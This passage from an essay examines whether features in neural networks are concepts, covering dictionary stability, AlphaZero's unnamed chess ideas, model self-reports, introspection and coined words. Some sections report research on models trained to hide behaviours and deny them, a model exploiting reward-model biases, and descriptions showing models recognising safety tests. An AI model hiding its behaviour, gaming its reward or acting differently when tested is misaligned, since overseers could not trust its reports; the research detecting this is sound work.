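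Even the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of the space in each dictionary. Similarly, two people can describe the same places on a map using different directions, one by how far north and east the places are, and the other by how far north-east and north-west.

The researchers then repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any of its features were stable, but an automatic method could still write high-scoring descriptions for many of them. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a distinction.

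A dictionary can also rebuild activations well without containing reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For the model Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well as the large one, but only 2% of its features closely matched features in the large one. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

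Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that if each of a network's activations is the sum of a few features from a fixed set, and the inputs are varied enough, then only one efficient dictionary describes the activations exactly. Any smaller dictionary would have to combine at least twice as many features to describe some inputs. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold the whole set will contain the most common features, and larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones.

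They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in all five larger dictionary sizes, which went up to 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. These results support the theory. They are also compatible with Paulo and Belrose's findings, because the theory predicts agreement mainly about common features, and large dictionaries contain many rare ones. But the proofs assume the linear representation hypothesis, and stable features could also come from a training method that favours the same convenient combinations every time.

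In all these experiments, researchers compared descriptions of an unchanged network, so the differences between dictionaries don't show that the network's own distinctions are unstable. Two dictionaries of English can likewise divide the senses of a word differently without any change in how people speak. But a researcher who finds one feature for, say, deception should not call it *the* model's concept of deception, because another dictionary might divide the same activity into three features or merge it with something else. The claim is safer if the feature reappears in other dictionaries and if removing it changes the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

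### Do features pass the tests for concepts?

Philosophers designed their tests for thinkers, but a feature could at most be a mental representation that a model uses in something like thought. This difference matters for each of the tests.

To satisfy Evans's generality constraint, a model that can represent a red cube and a blue ball must also be able to represent a blue cube and a red ball. Features seem to pass easily, since any two directions can be added together. But addition ignores order. If the activation for a scene were simply

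**red** + **cube** + **blue** + **ball**,

it would be the same for both scenes, and the network could not tell which thing was red. Transformers have a way around this, because they compute a separate activation for each word. Whether a model can combine "red" with any object it can represent is therefore a question about how the whole model works, and dictionaries alone cannot answer it. The theorem that Peng and colleagues proved doesn't answer it either. It assumes that every small set of features occurs together in some inputs, so it takes a kind of free recombination for granted.

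A feature that responds to red things might do no more than Brandom's parrot, which says "red" but infers nothing from it. To help test this, researchers could steer a model by strengthening the feature while it answers questions about an object, and check whether "it is coloured" becomes a more likely answer and "it is green" a less likely one. If the only change is that "red" appears more often, the feature is much like the parrot's habit. If the other answers also change, the feature has some of the inferential connections Brandom requires, though he would still ask whether the model has committed itself to anything.

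It is also unclear when a feature is in error. In 2017, OpenAI reported a single unit in a network whose activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". If it is highly active for a neutral review, the network may have misclassified the review, or the unit may never have tracked sentiment as people understand it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) say they think the unit probably tracks something that only overlaps with sentiment, and that researchers are biased towards seeing human concepts in networks.

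Millikan's theory offers a way to decide, based on what an ability is for. If training kept the unit because registering positive and negative opinions improved the network's predictions, then high activity for a neutral review is a mistake. But this standard applies only to features that have helped the network. If bracket depth never contributed to any prediction, the direction that carries it has no function, and a wrong value there is not an error. On this theory, removal experiments are relevant both to whether the network uses a feature and to whether that feature represents anything.

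Allen also required that an animal detect some of its own errors and learn from them. During training, a network improves because an outside procedure compares its output with the right answer and adjusts the network. Language models can detect and correct a mistake while working on a problem, but again the whole model does this.

### What philosophers say about language models

Much of the recent case for concepts in language models starts from what whole models can do. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across many subjects, and that they do more than repeat their training data. Its example was GPT-4, and later models reason far better. If concepts are abilities to draw inferences and apply knowledge to new cases, this reasoning is direct evidence that models have them. It is weaker evidence if concepts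 are mental representations, because good reasoning does not show what kind of process produced it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) addresses that gap. It considers whether models process representations as brains do or only memorise and look up patterns, and argues that representations explain part of their behaviour. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested whether models could work out concepts from descriptions after seeing a few examples of the task, and examined their internal activity. It reports that the resulting representations combine the structure of definitions with the graded boundaries typical of human categories. But people already have words for these concepts, and the models had learned from human writing, so the study provides little evidence about distinctions nobody has named.

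By contrast, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have literal meanings only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. One reply is that a model's word "elm" can mean elms because people use it that way, just as Putnam's did. The paper rejects this reply. Putnam intended to use the word as others did, but a critic can ask whether a model intends anything.

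These positions conflict less than they seem to. A model could process internal representations even if its words had no meaning of their own, just as an ant can keep track of its nest without meaning anything by it. The positions conflict directly only if having a concept also requires intentions, or a language whose words the thinker means. Davidson would have accepted something like the second condition, but many other philosophers who have proposed tests for concepts would not.

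### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero is a better place to look for unnamed concepts than a language model, because it learned chess without human games or text about them. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players did not have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that a learner can acquire and use on a new problem, and represented each one as a direction in AlphaZero's activations.

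1. **Choosing positions.** The researchers took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Whatever separated the two versions was something AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. **Extracting a direction.** Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred, **z**⁺, with those along a weaker one, **z**⁻. They then looked for the direction **v** with the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ|*v*ᵢ|, such that **v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ at every step *t* of the two continuations. (The difference also has to exceed some positive margin, or a **v** made up entirely of zeros would qualify.) For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.
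3. **Testing whether it can be taught.** For each direction, they collected positions that fitted it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. The requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. **Testing whether it is new.** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in the activations that grandmasters' games produced, and again from patterns produced by AlphaZero's own games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1%.

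Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the third step and 17 or 18 the fourth. The last step shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a human player may still have had the idea.

The student networks learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This suggests the chosen positions had something useful in common, even though no person had grouped them.

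Schut and colleagues then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept, or told the players which puzzles belonged together. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

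| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The researchers give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is therefore less certain than reported.

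It is also hard to tell what the grandmasters learned. After seeing several of AlphaZero's surprising solutions, they may simply have started to look for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this, but think players at this level already look for such moves. A control group could have settled the question by studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. The researchers made this kind of comparison with the student networks, but could not do so with people because they had only four grandmasters, each with a different set of concepts.

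One of the concepts shows how hard it can be to describe what the players may have learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, which later allowed White to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and at first solved none of the four puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's play, the grandmaster solved two of the four new ones. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term gain, but admit that it is unclear exactly what the positions have in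 common.

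## Can what a model has learned be put into words?

AlphaZero produces only moves and evaluations of positions, so nobody can ask it about its chess concepts. The simplest way to describe something a language model has learned is to ask the model. Researchers can also describe the model's internal activity themselves, or coin a word for a distinction that existing words do not fit.

### Asking the model

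To check a model's description of itself, researchers need to know what it has learned. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues controlled what language models learned by *fine-tuning* them, which means training them further on a narrow set of examples. The examples showed a behaviour, such as making risky bets, without describing it, but the models could often describe it afterwards. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a model that was trained on insecure code and could state "The code I write is insecure".

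This resembles the step from skill to statement that Karmiloff-Smith described in children. But most of the models' descriptions were less open-ended than this one. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, note that Betley's team mostly used structured answers, or measured the probability of a word chosen in advance, such as "risky". A model can give "risky" a higher probability than "cautious" even if it would never have come up with the word on its own.

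The change behind such descriptions can be very small. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced the effect with a single rank-1 *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones alone. If **W** is a table of weights in the network, the adapter replaces it with

**W** + **b****a**ᵀ.

For an activation **h**, the adapter adds (**a**·**h**)**b** to the result, which is a single direction **b** scaled by the number **a**·**h**. Steering the model along a single direction also reproduced the full effect, and the direction differed between kinds of behaviour.

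So the model's description of its choices may be true without being based on them. A single direction could make both risky bets and the word "risky" more likely.

In other cases, a model learns to follow a rule without learning to state it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five banned ingredients. The share of recipes that complied rose from 4% to about 90%. But when the model had to report the ban, the average number of the five ingredients it named fell from 0.48 before training to 0.16 with one training method and 0.07 with another.

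The second method penalised the ingredients' names wherever they appeared, and Agarwal concludes that the model learned to avoid the words in every context. If so, the test fails Shanks and St. John's Sensitivity Criterion, because a model that cannot write "butter" cannot report that butter is banned, whatever else it has learned. Questions that the model could answer with a letter or a "yes" would be fairer. However, Agarwal also added examples in which the model described its own constraint, and these did not restore the reports.

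### Does the model know anything special about itself?

A correct self-description may not need self-knowledge. If nearly all AI assistants refuse a certain request, a model that predicts "I would refuse" will usually be right, just as a person might correctly guess that they blink several times a minute without having counted.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions about themselves with predictions made without using the model's own answers, based on how other models behave or on a description of a generic AI assistant. It concludes that the self-descriptions mostly reflect general knowledge about AI. Larger models were not significantly more accurate about themselves than smaller ones. For behaviours where a high rate would be harmful, models' estimates for themselves were on average 0.15 lower than their estimates for a generic AI agent.

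By contrast, an earlier study by Felix Binder and colleagues, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises, found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had trained on records of that behaviour. The two results can both be right, since a model may have some information about itself that others lack and still rely mainly on general knowledge when it answers.

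Training a model on records of its own behaviour can improve its predictions of that behaviour, but *Strangers to Themselves* found that the training also changes the behaviour, so the predictions partly describe how the model behaved before. The improvement also did not carry over well to other behaviours.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) had more success by training across many models at once. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and gave each a known behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes it describe its behaviour.

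The main test used models whose behaviours the adapter had not been trained on. One set contained 56 models that their makers had trained to have hidden behaviours and not to admit them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be correct.

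Another model had learned dozens of ways to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 such behaviours, compared with two without it. But it never reported their shared aim, which was to get a high score. The adapter was trained on models that each had one behaviour to report, so it may have learned to list behaviours without identifying a common purpose.

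Without an adapter, models of three sizes described their behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better than the smallest. With an adapter, the success rate rose with model size, from 38% for the smallest to 77% for the largest. This shows that information about the behaviours can be decoded from the models, but it does not make the adapter's output a model's own report. Although the adapter gives its results in sentences, it learned, like a probe, from examples that researchers had labelled. It remains unclear whether the unmodified models could use the information in any other way.

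### Explaining a sum and noticing an inserted concept

A model can also get an answer right but wrongly explain how it got there. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the total, and another determines that the last digit is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

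Other models add in ways just as different from the school method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of helix, and propose that they add by a method similar to moving the hand of a clock. On a clock face numbered from 0 to 9, moving the hand nine places on from 6 brings it to 5. A model that learned to explain sums from human writing will naturally describe carrying, because textbooks cover it at length and almost never mention the clock method.

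Researchers rarely know what is happening inside a model well enough to check the model's account of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gets around this by adding the direction for a known concept, such as bread, to a model's activations. Lindsey then asks the model whether it notices an inserted thought and what the thought is about. The models sometimes answered both questions correctly. The best one did so about 20% of the time, according to Fonseca Rivera (2025) in *Training Introspective Behavior*.

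Naming the concept is weak evidence on its own, because steering a model towards bread makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. This effect does not so easily explain why a model would report that something had been inserted. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models can often detect an insertion without reliably identifying it, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common words for concrete things. This is the opposite of calling out "cat" in Strawson's naming game, because these models report that there is something to name without reliably naming it.

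The ability is also fragile. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) matched the 20% success rate with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but the model did far worse on closely related tasks, such as picking the inserted concept from a list. Choosing from a list should be easier than naming a concept unaided, so the original successes may depend on the exact wording of the question. Fonseca Rivera raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 0.4% to 85% by training it on the task, which shows that models can learn to detect insertions even if they don't do so reliably without that training.

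### Definitions without application

In the examples so far, models could do something that they described badly or not at all. A model can also describe something correctly but fail to do it, like the wine drinker who can define "tannic" but cannot taste tannins. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Afterwards, it correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

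They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, which gives 1 for every valid use and 0 for every invalid one. A *keystone* is a small set of questions that people answer correctly only if their interpretation *f* matches *f*\*. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get its definition wrong, so a teacher can discover the misunderstanding with one question. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere.

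The researchers used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these answers that were wrong, doubled for classification because a model that guesses is right half the time.

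| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The doubling makes classification look like the hardest task, although models made fewer mistakes in it than in the other two.

The researchers tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it whether what it had produced fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so in fewer than 2%. So GPT-4o's errors cannot all come from one fixed misunderstanding per concept.

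The paper's other test is harder to interpret. A model wrote and answered new questions about a concept, then graded its own answers, and the researchers treated every unexpected grade as a sign of misunderstanding. In one case, a person tells another, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." Claude 3.5 correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but then marked the answer wrong. It may have misunderstood "third cousin", or it may have miscounted the generations, as a person who knows what a third cousin is could easily do.

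The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of errors that they think no person would make, such as the failed rhyme, but they did not give people the same tasks. The assumption is plausible for rhyme schemes but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to judge posts from an online forum. Psychiatrists who shared a written definition of depression often disagreed about which patients had it, but nobody concluded that they did not understand the definition.

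The newest models tested date from early 2025, and later models reason much better, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. However, step-by-step reasoning did not remove the problem at the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons this way, got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not.

### Labelling features

If a model's own account is unreliable, people or other models can describe its features instead. A large dictionary has too many features for people to read through, so researchers usually automate the work:

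1. They collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly.
2. A language model reads these texts and writes a short label, such as "references to God".
3. Another model, which sees the label but not the feature, predicts which new texts will activate it. The label's score depends on how well the predictions match the feature's real activity.

How accurate a label seems depends heavily on which texts researchers test it on. Suppose a feature is active in 100 out of 10,000 texts. The 20 that activate it most are about God, and the other 80 are vaguely religious or awe-inspiring. The label "God" gets a perfect score if researchers test it only on texts like the top 20, but it fits just 20% of the texts in which the feature is active. The label "religious or awe-inspiring" fits all 100. But if it also fits 300 texts in which the feature is inactive, only a quarter of the texts it fits activate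 the feature.

This is roughly what happened with a well-known feature in a small language model. As *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains, researchers thought it represented God, but such features can respond to any vaguely religious text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. The labelling model also has to produce a label, so if no existing phrase fits a feature, it will give the nearest one. A middling score will not show whether the feature is noisy or no phrase describes it well.

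Some of the difficulty may come from the dictionaries. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can study the individual neurons of modern networks directly. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to combine unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes these findings to ordinary design flaws in the early networks and to weak tools for studying them. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) had one main function.

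*I Can See Everything* calls this an important result but warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% from earlier work, because the two figures measure different things. Many of these neurons also have minor, related functions. A label for a neuron's main function can therefore describe its strongest activity accurately but miss edge cases, as the label "God" did.

### Translating activity into sentences

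A label describes one feature in all the texts where it is active. Another approach describes everything in a single activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two modified copies of the model they want to study. The *verbaliser* turns an activation **h** into a paragraph of text, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover **h** from that text alone. Training reduces the average of

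|**h** − **ĥ**|²,

where **ĥ** is the reconstruction. This avoids the need for correct answers. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers count a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction.

They report the result as

1 − (average error / average squared distance of activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always gave the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After initial training on summaries of texts, the two copies scored 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised their scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, so even the best descriptions lose about a fifth of the variation.

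The two copies are much like the grader and the cutter in Lewis's signalling game. Both do well when the reconstructor decodes the verbaliser's descriptions correctly, and any shared code would work, including one in which "rabbit" means a prime number. The early training on summaries and a penalty for straying from it are meant to keep the words close to their English meanings. To check whether the words kept those meanings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, as we would expect if it depends on the words' ordinary meanings.

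The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a specific source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about specifics. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

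Editing a description is a stronger test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activations at that point mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the couplet ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of the model answered English questions in Russian because it represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

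Descriptions of how a model understands its situation are harder to confirm. In one safety test, Opus 4.6's answer gave no sign that it suspected a test, but the descriptions mentioned a constructed scenario. Such mentions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. However, the method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests for AI. A mention of testing may therefore reflect a conversation's topic as well as the model's suspicion about its purpose.

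Other tools read out individual words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how activity in a middle layer will affect the model's later output and lists the words that this activity makes more likely. The improved version recovers the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. But while a paragraph can describe a distinction that has no word, a list of existing words can only approximate it.

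Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult. Translating a network's activity into text has worked better, and Anthropic now uses it for some of its monitoring, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for such tools is also growing, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

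### Coining a word

All these methods describe what a model has learned in words people already have. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues argue for adding *neologisms*, new words for distinctions that existing words don't make. A useful word is general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative. "Doomscrolling" is an example, while a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful. People can also combine a new word with words they already know, which they cannot do with a direction in a network.

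Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary words may always be possible, but they reject the objection that it would do just as well as a name, because people could not easily talk about houses if they had to define a house each time. They answer the objection that models will come to share human concepts as they improve by arguing that models with superhuman abilities are likely to develop more concepts that people lack. A name does not explain such a concept, and Hewitt and colleagues add that people can learn it only if it is not too far beyond what they already understand.

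A language model converts each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers add one new word *w* to the vocabulary and put it in a set of requests. Each request *x* comes with a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected one *y*₋. They then adjust only the embedding of *w* to make *y*₊ more likely and *y*₋ less likely. Nothing else changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when *w* is absent.

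In one experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is at least 600 words". Google's Gemma model never met the researchers' length limits when the request used "ensure", but often did when it used the new word. Since the requests still stated the length in figures, the new word's meaning is closer to "and really keep to this" than to a particular length.

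A second word asked for variety. The researchers had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random would find the right number within *n* guesses with probability

1 − (8/9)ⁿ,

which is 69% after 10 guesses and over 99% after 40. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its average chance was only about 20%. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

The first two words taught the model something people wanted, but a third was meant to teach people about the model itself. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained the word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Asking for an extremely "good" response in this new sense produced effusive writing, and asking for an extremely "not good" one could produce a refusal. Gemma gave the "good" responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2.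 This suggests that the word tracks Gemma's scoring, but the difference is small, and "effusive" is the researchers' interpretation of what the word means.

### Asking what the new word means

In *Neologism Learning*, Hewitt and colleagues asked the model itself. They trained new words on seven simple concepts, such as flattery or single-sentence answers, and then asked Gemma for synonyms and descriptions. To test these, they used *plug-in evaluation*, which means putting the synonym or description in place of the new word and seeing whether it has the same effect. The score is

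(result − ordinary behaviour) / (behaviour in the training examples − ordinary behaviour).

One synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers was "lack". Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the answers in the training examples averaged 1.2. When asked for "a lack answer", Gemma averaged 15.8 sentences, so "lack" scores (42.9 − 15.8)/(42.9 − 1.2), or 65%. The table gives the scores from the main experiment, where the longer descriptions came from Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word.

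| What the new word elicits | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The longer descriptions often worked about as well as the words themselves. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers as instructions. But Gemma's answers could also show the behaviour they were meant to describe. If every answer about the word for short responses was short, Gemini could have inferred the behaviour from their length, without any description from Gemma. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with "like". They could rule this out by giving Gemini the same answers rewritten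 in a neutral style.

"Lack" also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call it a *machine-only synonym* because it affects models in a way that people would not expect. But their evidence about people's expectations is mainly their own surprise. Someone asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that it should leave things out. Both models come from Google, so models from other developers may not respond the same way.

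The researchers also tested whether new words combine, as Evans's generality constraint would require. They trained three words together, one each for responses that were short, contained numbers, or were more probable according to Gemini. When they asked for all three at once, 39% of responses were short, 47% contained numbers and 67% were more probable. The combined score of 0.48 was higher than the 0.39 Gemma scored from a few examples without new words. But the score averages each word's success separately, so it does not measure how often a single response met all three requests.

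### Would a coined word keep its meaning?

These words are more stable than human ones in one respect. The embedding is a fixed list of numbers, so it cannot drift as an explorer's use of "leebish" might. But its effect depends on the model, so the same embedding could have a different effect, or none, in a retrained model.

A fixed embedding also does not settle how the word applies to new cases. During training, each rejected response acts as a correction, but the corrections stop when training ends. If the word then produces something unexpected, the researchers must decide whether the model has made a mistake or the word always meant something slightly different from what they thought. The tanners have the same problem with the first goatskin, but they can all use the word and correct each other. In *Neologism Learning*, Gemma could respond to a new word but could not produce it, because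 the researchers added the word only to the model's input. People could therefore never see the model apply the word to something and correct its use.

An experiment could test whether correction in both directions matters. Researchers would first have to let the model produce the word. They could then form many small groups of people and models and give every group the same examples of, say, one of AlphaZero's unnamed chess ideas. In half the groups, members would take turns applying the word to new positions and correcting one another. In the other half, members would see the same number of positions with the word already applied, but could not respond.

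Afterwards, everyone would apply the word, without help, to positions unlike any they had discussed. If correction stabilises the word, members of the first kind of group should agree more with one another. But they could agree just because they had settled on an easier distinction, so the researchers should also check whether the word still picks out positions where AlphaZero's idea leads to a better move.

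A further test would be to replace members one at a time, as Steels and Belpaeme did with their agents, and to swap the model for a newer version. A word that depends only on an embedding should fail when the model is swapped, but one that the group maintains should recover because the remaining members can correct the newcomer.
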